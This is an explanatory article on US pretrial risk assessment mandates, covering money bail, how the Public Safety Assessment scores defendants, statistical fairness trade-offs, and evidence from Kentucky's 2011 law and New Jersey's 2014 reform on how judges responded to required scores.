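# Pretrial risk assessment mandates and the coalitions they left for AI regulation

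## How pretrial risk scores work and why reformers wanted them required

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a formula that estimates how likely an arrested person is, if released, to miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. During the 2010s, American bail reformers persuaded several state legislatures to require courts to use these tools, usually as part of a plan to reduce or abolish money bail. Between 2016 and 2020, many civil rights groups and some of the organizations that had promoted the scores turned against them. In November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk scores statewide.

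The dispute later carried over into AI policy. Encode, a youth group that began as a campaign against the California law, went on to co-sponsor state bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). It is less clear how much the bail fight shaped such alliances. No published study appears to compare bail mandates with frontier AI law directly, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference.

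### Money bail

Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge or magistrate usually decides where the accused person will wait for trial. The decision can be very quick. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Utah the judge decides without a hearing or arguments from either side, using an electronic file that contains the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and whatever criminal record the judge chooses to look up.

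The judge can release the person on a promise to return, which lawyers call release on recognizance, or add conditions such as regular check-ins or an ankle monitor. In some cases the law allows preventive detention, which means jailing the accused because no release condition is enough. The judge can also set money bail, which makes release depend on a payment. Defendants with enough savings deposit the full sum and get it back by appearing in court. Others pay a bail bond company a fee, commonly about a tenth of the total, and the company guarantees the rest. The company keeps the fee even if prosecutors drop the case. Someone who cannot raise the fee stays in jail, although the judge has formally allowed release.

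Many courts set bail from a schedule that lists an amount for each criminal charge. Nearly 70 percent of counties used these schedules to some degree, according to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a 2018 article by Brandon Buskey and Andrea Woods for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They report that people awaiting trial made up 76 percent of the local jail population. Two days in jail can lead a person to lose a job, a home or custody of a child, they write, and studies have repeatedly found that pretrial jailing itself raises the likelihood of conviction.

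There is little evidence that money bail improves court appearance or public safety. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* reports that no study with adequate methods shows that up-front payment does either. APPR (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research) trains courts to use the main alternative to money bail, so it is not a neutral source. The guide also notes that in nearly all states a defendant forfeits bail for missing court but not for committing a new crime, so the money gives no added reason to avoid crime. By contrast, reminders by text, phone or post improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent.

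Courts have sometimes acted on such findings without a new risk score. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, agreed in a 2019 settlement to stop requiring cash bail for most misdemeanors, after a finding that its bail system deepened poverty without meaningfully promoting safety. A ruling upheld that policy in October 2026 (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

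### Why a score looked like the replacement

Statistical prediction in American criminal justice began with parole. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, built a tool to forecast which prisoners would violate parole. Laufer (2019) recounts in *Compounding Injustice* that Burgess and many of his successors used race or national origin as an explicit input, and that a California tool still did so in the 1970s.

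Bail reformers took up the idea for a different purpose, to get people released. In 1961 the Vera Foundation, later the Vera Institute of Justice, began interviewing arrested people in Manhattan and giving them points for ties to the city such as a steady address, a job and nearby family. Staff recommended high scorers for release without payment. Two decades later, the criminologists Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse proposed using the same kind of forecast for the opposite purpose. Their "selective incapacitation" meant picking out the riskiest offenders for confinement on actuarial evidence. A court can use a risk formula for either purpose, and much of the later conflict among reformers was about which one courts would choose.

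The modern push dates from 2013. In January the Conference of Chief Justices, whose members head the state court systems, endorsed the Conference of State Court Administrators' *Evidence-Based Pretrial Release* (2013) and urged courts to adopt risk assessment and to presume release without financial conditions. In November the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2013), a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, announced a national scoring tool, soon known as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tool was meant to reduce spending on pretrial jail and protect the public better, a combination that appealed to both parties. Tim Murray, then director of the Pretrial Justice Institute, a leading reform group, called the research "an historic step forward" in a statement carried in *Kentucky Highlighted for Using National Model for Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2013).

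Buskey and Woods record the slogan of the period as "replacing wealth with risk". A score could be as fast and uniform as a bail schedule, but it would sort people by something more relevant than wealth. Supporters also expected a formula to be less erratic and less biased than a judge's hunch. The argument for uniformity also supports requiring the score, because if each judge may decide whether to look at it, two people with the same record can still be treated very differently in neighboring courtrooms.

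### Scoring one defendant

The PSA uses nine facts, eight about the person's criminal history and current case and one about age. It leaves out race, income, address and employment. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear (FTA), another from 1 to 6 for new criminal arrest (NCA), and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal arrest.

Police arrest a hypothetical 30-year-old for a nonviolent offense while an earlier charge is still pending. The defendant has one misdemeanor conviction, no jail sentence, and one missed court date in the past two years. The table applies the point values in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020); a dash means the factor does not count toward that outcome.

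| Factor | Answer | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court, past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
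| Missed court, longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **5** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **No flag** |

A conversion chart turns point totals into results. Three or four FTA points convert to a scaled FTA score of 4, five or six NCA points convert to a scaled NCA score of 4, and the violence flag appears at four violence points. A single fact can change these results. If the same defendant were 22, two more NCA points would raise the scaled NCA score to 5. If the new charge were violent, the violence total would rise from two to four, which would trigger the flag.

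A score places the defendant in a group, and the court learns how often people in that group failed in past data. It is not a forecast about this particular person. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, gives the example of a score that corresponds to a 60 percent risk because 60 percent of the people with that score reoffended in the validation study. A validation study compares the tool's predictions with what happened to people whose data was not used to build it.

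### From score to recommendation

Each jurisdiction turns the two scores into guidance for judges with a grid, which APPR calls a release conditions matrix. FTA scores run along one side and NCA scores along the other. A local team of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and jail staff decides what goes in each box.

Those teams decide differently, even with the same formula and inputs. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the invented defendant is released with one phone call and one meeting a month. Under the grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a defendant with the same scores gets intensive supervision, with twice as many calls and meetings. The gap is wider at higher scores. For a person with two 5s, New Jersey recommends release with home detention or electronic monitoring,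 while New Orleans holds a detention hearing.

APPR says in *Promoting Success* that the grid "should never include detention" because the law on who may be detained has to come first. New Orleans and New Jersey both included it anyway. If the invented defendant's new charge is violent and the flag goes up, New Orleans moves the case up one level, to a detention hearing. New Jersey's preliminary recommendation becomes no release, which stands if state law allows detention for that charge. Yet Buskey and Woods report that police rearrested only about 8.6 to 11 percent of flagged people for a violent offense within six months of release. Whether a one-in-ten chance justifies jail depends on how much risk a community will accept, which cannot be determined from statistics.

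Legislatures can change the release recommendation without changing the score. In June 2022 New Jersey enacted a law requiring pretrial staff to recommend no release for certain gun charges, and the courts rewrote their framework to match, as New Jersey Courts (2022) explained in a directive that August. A person charged with possessing a machine gun now gets the same recommendation whether their scores are the lowest possible or the highest. Mesa County, Colorado, went further and used a grid that combines risk with the seriousness of the offense.

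A more fundamental problem with drawing a recommendation from a score is that the PSA estimates only what will happen if the court releases someone and does nothing else. It doesn't estimate what bail or supervision would change. Imai and colleagues divide people into four groups: those who would avoid a new arrest with or without cash bail, those who would avoid one only with bail, those who would avoid one only without it, and those who would be arrested again either way. The score doesn't identify a person's group, so a court can't tell whether bail would prevent a high-scoring person's arrest or harm a low-scoring person. The supervision research that APPR cites is consistent with this concern, since two studies found that monitoring low-risk people either didn't help them or made their results worse.

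### Two ideas of a fair score

A required score has to be fair to different groups, and fairness has more than one statistical meaning. A tool is calibrated if each score corresponds to the same observed rate of the outcome in every group. If 40 percent of white defendants with a score of 4 are arrested again, 40 percent of Black defendants with a 4 should be too. Most tool designers test for this property or a similar one.

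A defendant may care about something else: the false positive rate. This is the share of people who would not have missed court or had a new arrest but whom the tool labeled high risk. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed how the two ideas collide. The identity in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, is

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

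- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group that has a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who do have a new arrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labeled low risk.

The identity follows from the definitions of its terms. The share of a group correctly labeled high risk is p × (1−FNR). For each of those correct labels there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share wrongly labeled high risk, and dividing that by 1−p, the share with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate.

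A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the rearrest rate is 50 percent, so 500 people are rearrested, and the tool labels 300 of them high risk. Given its PPV, it must also give that label to 200 of the 500 who are not rearrested, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the second group, the rearrest rate is 30 percent. The tool gives the label to 180 of the 300 people who are rearrested and 120 of the 700 who are not, a false positive rate of about 17 percent. A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group.

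Redesigning the score cannot remove the conflict while base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found a similar result for average scores. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people in it who fail. If people who fail must also have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't, the equations have a solution only when the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

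Chouldechova's real data came from Broward County, Florida, where a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored 6,150 Black and white defendants. Recidivism rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, but its error rates differed widely by race, so the news organization ProPublica and the tool's maker could both cite accurate figures in their public dispute over racial bias.

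Both p and the consequences of a high-risk label are open to argument. The data behind p record arrests, and police make more arrests where they patrol more heavily, so Buskey and Woods suggest that the tools may be predicting the behavior of law enforcement. If so, calibrating to arrests builds the difference in policing into the score. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers uses in which a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty. If the label instead brought a ride to court, a false positive would waste some money but hurt nobody, so the harm from unequal errors depends heavily on what the local grid prescribes for that label.

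### Permitting, funding, requiring and regulating

Laws on risk assessment do quite different things, though people on all sides of the bail debate spoke loosely of laws "adopting" it. Some laws only permit a tool. Chouldechova cites statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia that let judges use risk scores in sentencing so long as the sentence stays within accepted guidelines. Other laws fund software, staff or studies and leave the decision to local courts. Private funders have often done the same, as when Arnold Ventures paid scientists to build the PSA.

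A mandate requires an institution to use a tool. According to *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020), California's Senate Bill 10 of 2018 would have abolished cash bail and required counties to use a "validated" tool. Mandates differ in whom they bind. A law may require staff to calculate a score, require the judge to consider it, or, like New Jersey's gun provision, fix the recommendation but leave the judge free to depart from it, which is called an override.

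Regulation sets conditions, such as published weights or regular testing, on a tool that courts can choose whether to use. Here too, a private body set conditions early. The PSA's license terms, in the APPR (2022) version, bar courts from merging the three results into one number or calculating scores by hand, and require them to show each person's answers on the report.

Use of the tools never depended on mandates alone. By 2015, three years before Senate Bill 10, 42 of the 46 California counties with pretrial services already reported using one. Adoption continued after California voters rejected the law, which would have made scores compulsory and abolished cash bail. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use the PSA statewide, along with about 150 counties and cities, well over half of which started in 2021 or later.

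### Whether the tools were ready to be required

"Immature" is a judgment with no legal definition. Here it describes a tool that a law requires before four things exist: local validation, evidence of the tool's effect on real decisions, an agreed standard for its errors, and independent checking. Whether bail scores fit that description is disputed, and the answer differs from one criterion to the next.

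APPR acknowledges in its guide that a jurisdiction new to the PSA will not know its local success rates until it has used the tool and analyzed the results. APPR also says the developers assembled 1.5 million cases nationally but could use only about half, because in the others people had been detained or the records were incomplete. Buskey and Woods add that a tool built on older data will tend to overstate today's risk, because those data predate reforms such as text reminders. Local validation can come years after adoption. Pennington County, South Dakota, began using the PSA in 2018, and *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) came out in January 2025.

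Most evidence about how the scores affected real decisions arrived after the early mandates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarizes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which assigned cases between 2017 and 2019 and in which the PSA had a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall. A tool can predict well without changing judges' decisions much.

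There was no agreed standard for errors, and validation could not supply one because of the identity above. The Bureau of Justice Assistance acknowledges that there is little empirical guidance on where to draw the line between risk categories. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, doesn't help with that choice. It is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who failed above a randomly chosen person who did not, and by industry convention 0.7 is good. Buskey and Woods infer from this that even the best tools "err 30 to 40 percent of the time". That overreaches, because the AUC describes rankings of pairs, not the share of defendants whom a court misjudges.

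The objection that outsiders cannot check risk scores now applies only partly to the PSA. Buskey and Woods complained in 2018 that designers kept weights and data to themselves, which prevented any widespread outside audit. The PSA's point table is now public, so anyone can check a score by hand. But the table doesn't let outsiders check the data behind the points, and Faddoul and colleagues still called the underlying statistical model opaque. The PSA's sponsor, Arnold Ventures, also funds research on risk scores, including work by critics such as Imai and colleagues, who argue that risk scores as a class are designed to answer the wrong question and whose work it partly funded.

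Defenders reply that these were among the most validated instruments in public use, and they have evidence for this, at least for the PSA. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) is a broad summary of research that APPR has committed to updating as new studies appear. Faddoul and colleagues report that California's Judicial Council, which Senate Bill 10 required to list validated tools, was concerned that only the PSA seemed to meet the bill's validation requirements. That concern supports the defenders' claim for the PSA but weakens it for the other tools then in use. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, in *Federal Probation*, cites research suggesting that actuarial tools predict behavior better than professional judgment alone. Buskey and Woods had already argued that research had not yet shown the tools to be better than judges at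 bail decisions. They also noted that "validated" has no standard definition and that many validation studies never look for racial disparities.

The strongest part of the defense is that the bail schedules the scores were meant to replace would fail all four tests, and courts had used them for decades. That is a good reason for a court to try a score, but a weaker reason for a statute to require one. A court that chose a tool can drop it after poor results in a local study, while a court under a mandate must wait for the legislature to act.

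## Kentucky: what judges did when the law required a score

Kentucky was among the first states to require judges to consider a risk score, and researchers have studied the results closely. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), pretrial staff there have scored defendants since 1976, but for decades a judge could set bail without hearing the score. House Bill 463, a criminal justice law that took effect in June 2011, required judges to consider the score and recommended release without money bail for most defendants.

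### A fast, nearly unanimous law

Kentucky passed the law mainly because of the cost of prisons. Its inmate population grew 45 percent between 2000 and 2010, compared with 13 percent nationally, according to *Safe, Fair and Effective Pretrial Justice is Crucial to Law Enforcement*, an International Association of Chiefs of Police article by a Kentucky police supporter of the law. Public defenders also backed the bill. In *Initial Appearance of Counsel Vital to Client Pretrial Release*, published in their 2011 newsletter, Valetta Browne urged defenders to attend a client's first court date because it was their first chance to see the score and argue for a lower bond.

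*House Bill 463* met little resistance in the Kentucky General Assembly. Legislators introduced it on February 11, 2011, and the governor signed it 20 days later. The Democratic-controlled House first passed it 97 to 2 and approved the final version 96 to 1. The Republican-controlled Senate voted 38 to 0. But the bill ran to about 150 pages and also covered drug sentences, parole, treatment and jail costs, so these votes are weak evidence of how much legislators supported the risk score.

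The bail section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), looks strict. If a defendant poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is unlikely to endanger others, the court "shall order" release on the person's own recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing up front. Moderate-risk defendants get the same terms, but the court must consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

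However, the section left judges to decide who was low or moderate risk, and it did not mention the risk score. An amendment to the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, effective in July 2012, added an explicit instruction to consider the pretrial risk assessment. Researchers still date the requirement to June 2011, when the risk level became a fixed part of the pretrial officer's phone briefing to the judge.

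The bill's lead sponsor had added a floor amendment that kept judges' discretion to find someone a flight risk or a danger. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a judge could override the recommendation just by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The section required a written order only when a judge denied a jailed person the daily credit toward bail that the law had also created.

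### What legislators knew in 2011

Kentucky's tool was well tested by the standards of later mandates. The JFA Institute, a research group in Washington, had validated it for the state. West (2011), in *Federal study validates risk-assessment tool used by Kentucky courts for pretrial release*, relayed the court administrators' announcement that the tool ranked among the best in the country at predicting how released defendants would behave. The announcement came in June, after the bill had passed. The version that judges would hear about had been in use only since March 18.

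The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the criminal justice system* defined a pretrial risk assessment as an "objective, research based, validated assessment tool" that measures risk. Legislators held treatment and supervision programs to a higher standard, counting them as "evidence-based" only if research proved that they reliably reduced recidivism. A pretrial tool only had to predict risk, and nobody had to show that giving it to judges would improve outcomes.

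The closest thing to evidence about effects was an analysis of 135,151 cases, published in the public defenders' newsletter, which found that failure rates stayed steady whatever the release rate. That was encouraging, but a court that releases more people may have lower-risk defendants or better supervision, so a legislator couldn't use the comparison to predict what would happen if a court released more of the people it had been holding.

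### Where the legislature drew the line

The score came from a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points and a conviction for felony escape added 3, while most other factors added 1 or 2. Unlike the PSA, the checklist gave points for lacking a settled local address or a steady means of support. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

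The hypothetical 30-year-old from the PSA example has a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date. With a minor new charge, a settled address, a steady income and no history of drug or alcohol abuse, this person would score 11. The judge would hear only the word "moderate", and the recommendation would be release without money bail.

Albright reports that about 90 percent of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, but before the law, judges had released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend release without money bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The law therefore called for a very large change in practice. The size of that change depended on the cutoff legislators chose, which they could not have derived from the validation study.

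### The rise in release, and how it faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to study the law's effects. She tracked bail decisions, release, missed court dates and rearrests over several years, looking for abrupt changes in June 2011, when the law took effect. Such a change would be evidence that the law had an effect, though it couldn't show which part of the law was responsible.

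The share of people released without having to post bail rose abruptly, by 13 percentage points, in the months after the scores became mandatory, according to a summary of the study by The Intercept (2020). The increase was larger for people with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet.

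The effect on jail was much smaller. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points. The rate actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, or about a ninth as much. Part of the difference between 13 points and 4 is probably because many of the people whom judges excused from paying bail would have paid and gone home anyway.

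Missed court dates and rearrests before trial both increased. This undercut the main argument for the scores, that courts could use them to release more people without reducing safety. But the increases don't show that the scores predicted badly. Kentucky's law recommended leniency below the cutoff and made no recommendation above it, so it gave judges no new reason to detain the riskiest people. When a court releases more people without detaining others in their place, missed court dates and rearrests are likely to increase somewhat even if the score is good.

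Statewide, white defendants gained more than Black defendants from the move away from money bail, because judges in rural, mostly white counties changed their habits more than judges in the cities. A Black defendant in Louisville was thus less likely to benefit because of where the arrest took place. After accounting for different regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention. This matched neither the critics' prediction that the scores would widen the gaps within each region nor the supporters' prediction that the gaps would close.

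Several other changes could have affected these numbers. House Bill 463 required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which changed the mix of people reaching a judge. It also capped bail for some offenses and gave many jailed defendants a credit of $100 a day toward their bail, so a person held on $500 bail could leave after five days regardless of their risk score. The fading is also hard to interpret because Kentucky switched to the PSA in July 2013, partway through it, so the later data mix the effects of judges' old habits with those of the new tool.

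### Prediction and recommendation

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used the same law to study a narrower question, whether judges responded to the prediction or to the legislature's advice about what to do with it. Kentucky suits this question because the formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013, while the advice began in June 2011.

If judges cared only about information, the advice should have changed nothing for a judge who already knew the risk level. Albright's alternative theory is that judges also worry about blame. When a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, the mistake is public. When a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can ever see the mistake. In simplified form, the model has a judge set money bail when

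P(misconduct) × cost of blame > P(jail) × cost of jailing

Here P(misconduct) is the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and P(jail) is the chance that a defendant given money bail stays in jail. Suppose those chances are 20 and 50 percent, and the judge weighs blame at 10 and jailing at 3. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature recommends release, the judge can share the blame, and the weight on blame falls to 7. The left side drops to 1.4, so the judge releases the same defendant, even though the risk hasn't changed.

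Albright's data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions and exclude the offenses for which police were now supposed to issue citations, which removes one of the problems with a simple before-and-after comparison. One test compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. Another looked only at cases near the cutoff, where people with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, and checked whether the gap between the two groups grew after June 2011.

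Bail without money became about 50 percent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase could have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time, but Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone made bail without money 30 to 40 percent more common for cases near the cutoff. The recommendation even affected people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Their rate of bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points, although judges could easily have seen without a formula that they were low risk.

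This is good evidence that advice changes decisions independently of prediction, but weaker evidence about why. The pattern would look the same whether judges feared blame, respected the legislature, or found it easier to go along with the default. The court records don't show what judges and officers said to each other. The data stop in mid-2013, so they can't show whether the effect of the advice lasted.

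Albright's account has some support outside the courts. It cites research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, so that study can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the predictions.

### Overrides by race

Judges' freedom to override also affected who benefited. Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. An earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found this difference among people rated moderate risk. That group was important in Kentucky because it included everyone who scored 6 to 13 points, and judges had the most room to disagree with that label.

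Stevenson's finding of no change in detention gaps doesn't contradict this, because Albright measured the judge's first bail decision, while Stevenson measured who stayed in jail, which also depends on who can pay. The override gap may exist because judges heard something about the case that the checklist left out, or because they read the same facts differently depending on the defendant's race. An audit of the formula alone would have missed the gap, since judges could set different bail for two people with identical scores.

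A study in Prince William County, Virginia, shows how widely a court and a risk assessment tool can differ. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) examined 1,990 cases from 2016 to 2019.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended detention | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Court detained | 59.5% | 45.0% |

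Judges detained four times as many people as the tool recommended, and the racial gap was about as wide in their decisions as in the tool's advice. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues estimate that, among defendants who would have made their court dates and committed no new offense, courts detained 51.4 percent of those who were Black and 39.7 percent of those who were white. These estimates are less certain than the raw counts because the data don't record missed court dates or new offenses, so the researchers had to use a statistical model to infer who would have missed court or reoffended.

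### The Dane County trial

All of the Kentucky evidence comes from observing a change in the law. The randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is a cleaner test of what happens when a judge sees a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes how a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. The number determined whether the judge received the PSA, so the assignment was effectively random. Along with the three PSA results, the judge got an overall recommendation, which they could accept, modify or ignore.

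Judges mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, Wisconsin's name for release on recognizance. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so a person given cash bail had to deposit the full amount. The PSA's overall effect was negligible. Judges were somewhat more lenient toward women when they saw the score, but their decisions about men barely changed.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) later tested whether the score made judges' decisions more accurate. It in effect counts a decision as correct if the judge set cash bail for someone who would otherwise have failed, or a signature bond for someone who would not. By this measure, the PSA recommendations did not improve judges' accuracy, and following them automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Judges ignoring good advice therefore does not fully explain the weak result in Dane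 County.

One plausible reason a recommendation mattered in Kentucky but not in Dane County is that Kentucky's legislature had put its authority behind a cutoff far from existing practice, while nobody required Dane County's judges to consider the local guidance they received. The Dane County trial tested offering judges a score, not requiring them to consider one. A direct test would randomly assign a legal requirement to some courts and not others, but no one appears to have run one.

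The trial also has limits. The first analyses used only each person's first arrest, because a later arrest can depend on the earlier bail decision. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) developed a method for including repeat arrests. The same judge also handled cases with and without scores. A judge who learns from the scores may apply that learning to cases without them, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate extra judges with various biases, and the estimated effect changed depending on how judges were assumed to behave.

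Imai and colleagues have since run a similar trial in four Utah counties. In a 2026 paper, they used it to study whom cash bail would help, not whether judges decide better when they see the PSA.

Evidence from other courts is mixed. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025), by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, found that after a large Texas county adopted a score, it released more people without money bail and detained fewer, and violent rearrests did not rise. But Hochstedler Webb and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of that work, note that the drop in detention shrank after only a few months, faster than the similar decline in Kentucky.

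### Why the simulation promised so much more

Many supporters of risk scores expected a much larger effect. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City arrests and simulated what would happen if it made the release decisions. They estimated that the city could cut its jail population by 42 percent with no increase in crime, or cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people.

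The researchers could not know how jailed people would have behaved if released, so their simulation relied on cases having reached strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, used the model to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. The outcomes were known because the model chose only among people who had actually been released.

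The simulation did not include judges who could reject the model's recommendation. It compared judges deciding alone with a model deciding alone. In Kentucky and Dane County, the comparison was between judges deciding alone and judges who were given a risk score. The simulated model also kept crime at the same level by jailing some people whom judges would have released while freeing a larger number whom judges would have held, whereas Kentucky recommended only releases. The New York model was more elaborate than Kentucky's 12-question checklist, so we can infer little from its accuracy about the checklist's.

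Judges may also be pursuing aims that the simulation leaves out. Virginia gives judges risk scores at sentencing, and Stevenson and Doleac found that judges there were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth raises the predicted risk of a new offense, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A researcher who counts only new offenses will record that leniency as an error. *Judging Risk*, a study by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes toward it.

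A required score gets someone out of jail only if the recommendation differs from what the judge would have done anyway, the judge then follows it, and the change in bail determines whether the person goes home. Kentucky began with 37 points of possible extra release but lost most of it at the later steps. A validation study tests none of these steps, so it can show that the score ranks people well without showing a legislature how many people will be released or whether anyone will be safer.

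A legislature that wants a particular outcome can restrict judges' choices directly, as New Jersey did when it combined a required score with new limits on money bail. Kentucky's House Bill 463 let a judge who disagreed with the score set money bail by saying "flight risk" over the phone. A later Kentucky bill (Kentucky General Assembly, 2024) would have required a validated tool and barred courts from holding the defendants it covered on money bail, except for some high-risk people.

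## New Jersey: a required score with a coalition that largely held

New Jersey also required a risk score, but its legislature changed far more of the surrounding system than Kentucky's had. The Criminal Justice Reform Act of 2014 nearly ended money bail, let judges detain dangerous defendants, set deadlines for bringing jailed people to trial, and had court staff score everyone police booked into jail on a new charge. It took effect on January 1, 2017. Two years later, the main groups behind the law still supported it, although many national civil rights groups had by then publicly opposed risk scores.

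### The bargain of 2014

New Jersey's constitution used to guarantee bail to almost every defendant. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner, who led the reform, describes two problems with this in *Hobbs Lecture* (2020). Poor people who posed little risk stayed in jail because they couldn't raise small sums, while people accused of violent crimes could leave if they had the money. In 2012 Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, proposed to solve the second problem by letting judges detain high-risk defendants, but the legislature did not act.

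The first problem got attention a year later, when *New Jersey Jail Population Analysis* (VanNostrand, 2013) examined who was in the county jails on a single day in October 2012. The Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns against punitive drug laws, was a partner in the study. Rabner recounts that 38.5 percent of inmates were held only because they couldn't meet the terms of their bail, and 12 percent could have left for $2,500 or less.

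In June 2013 the courts announced a committee of more than 30 people, chaired by Rabner, to work on both problems. The acting attorney general and the state's public defender, Joseph Krakora, attended in person, along with judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, senior aides to the governor and the legislature, and the policy counsel of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The committee's 27 recommendations of March 2014 were nearly unanimous. It asked legislators to treat the main bail proposals as "an interdependent proposal" so that they wouldn't pass only the popular parts.

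Christie and the prosecutors got preventive detention, and in exchange the defense side got limits on how courts could use it. The judge must release the defendant unless a prosecutor asks for detention. Even then, the law presumes release, and the defendant gets a hearing with a lawyer. Prosecutors must hand over evidence before that hearing, and the state supreme court later required them to disclose more than federal law does.

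For everyone else, a judge must start with release on recognizance or an unsecured bond and then consider the least restrictive conditions that don't involve money. A judge may set money bail only as a last resort, and only to secure a court appearance.

Prosecutors must also indict detained defendants within 90 days and bring them to trial within another six months, with an outer limit of two years. The clock stops for pretrial motions, competency examinations and several other delays, so detention can last longer than these limits suggest. When Rabner gave the lecture in April 2019, no court had yet released anyone under the two-year limit.

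The reform let judges openly hold people they considered dangerous, which they had previously done by setting bail too high to pay. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ bail reform showing early signs of success, report finds*, Krakora credits the change with an "intellectually honest" discussion in court about who should be in jail.

The legislature passed the act on August 4, 2014, and Christie signed it a week later. Detention also required a constitutional amendment, which voters approved that November by 61.8 to 38.2 percent. The reform thus had a public mandate two years before the national argument over biased scores intensified.

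### Two years of preparation

Kentucky's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. New Jersey's courts had more than two years between the signing and the start date, and they needed most of that time. The Arnold Foundation paid the full cost of developing the PSA and adapted it with data from tens of thousands of New Jersey cases. The data gave the state some local evidence before the mandate began, which many later users of the tool lacked.

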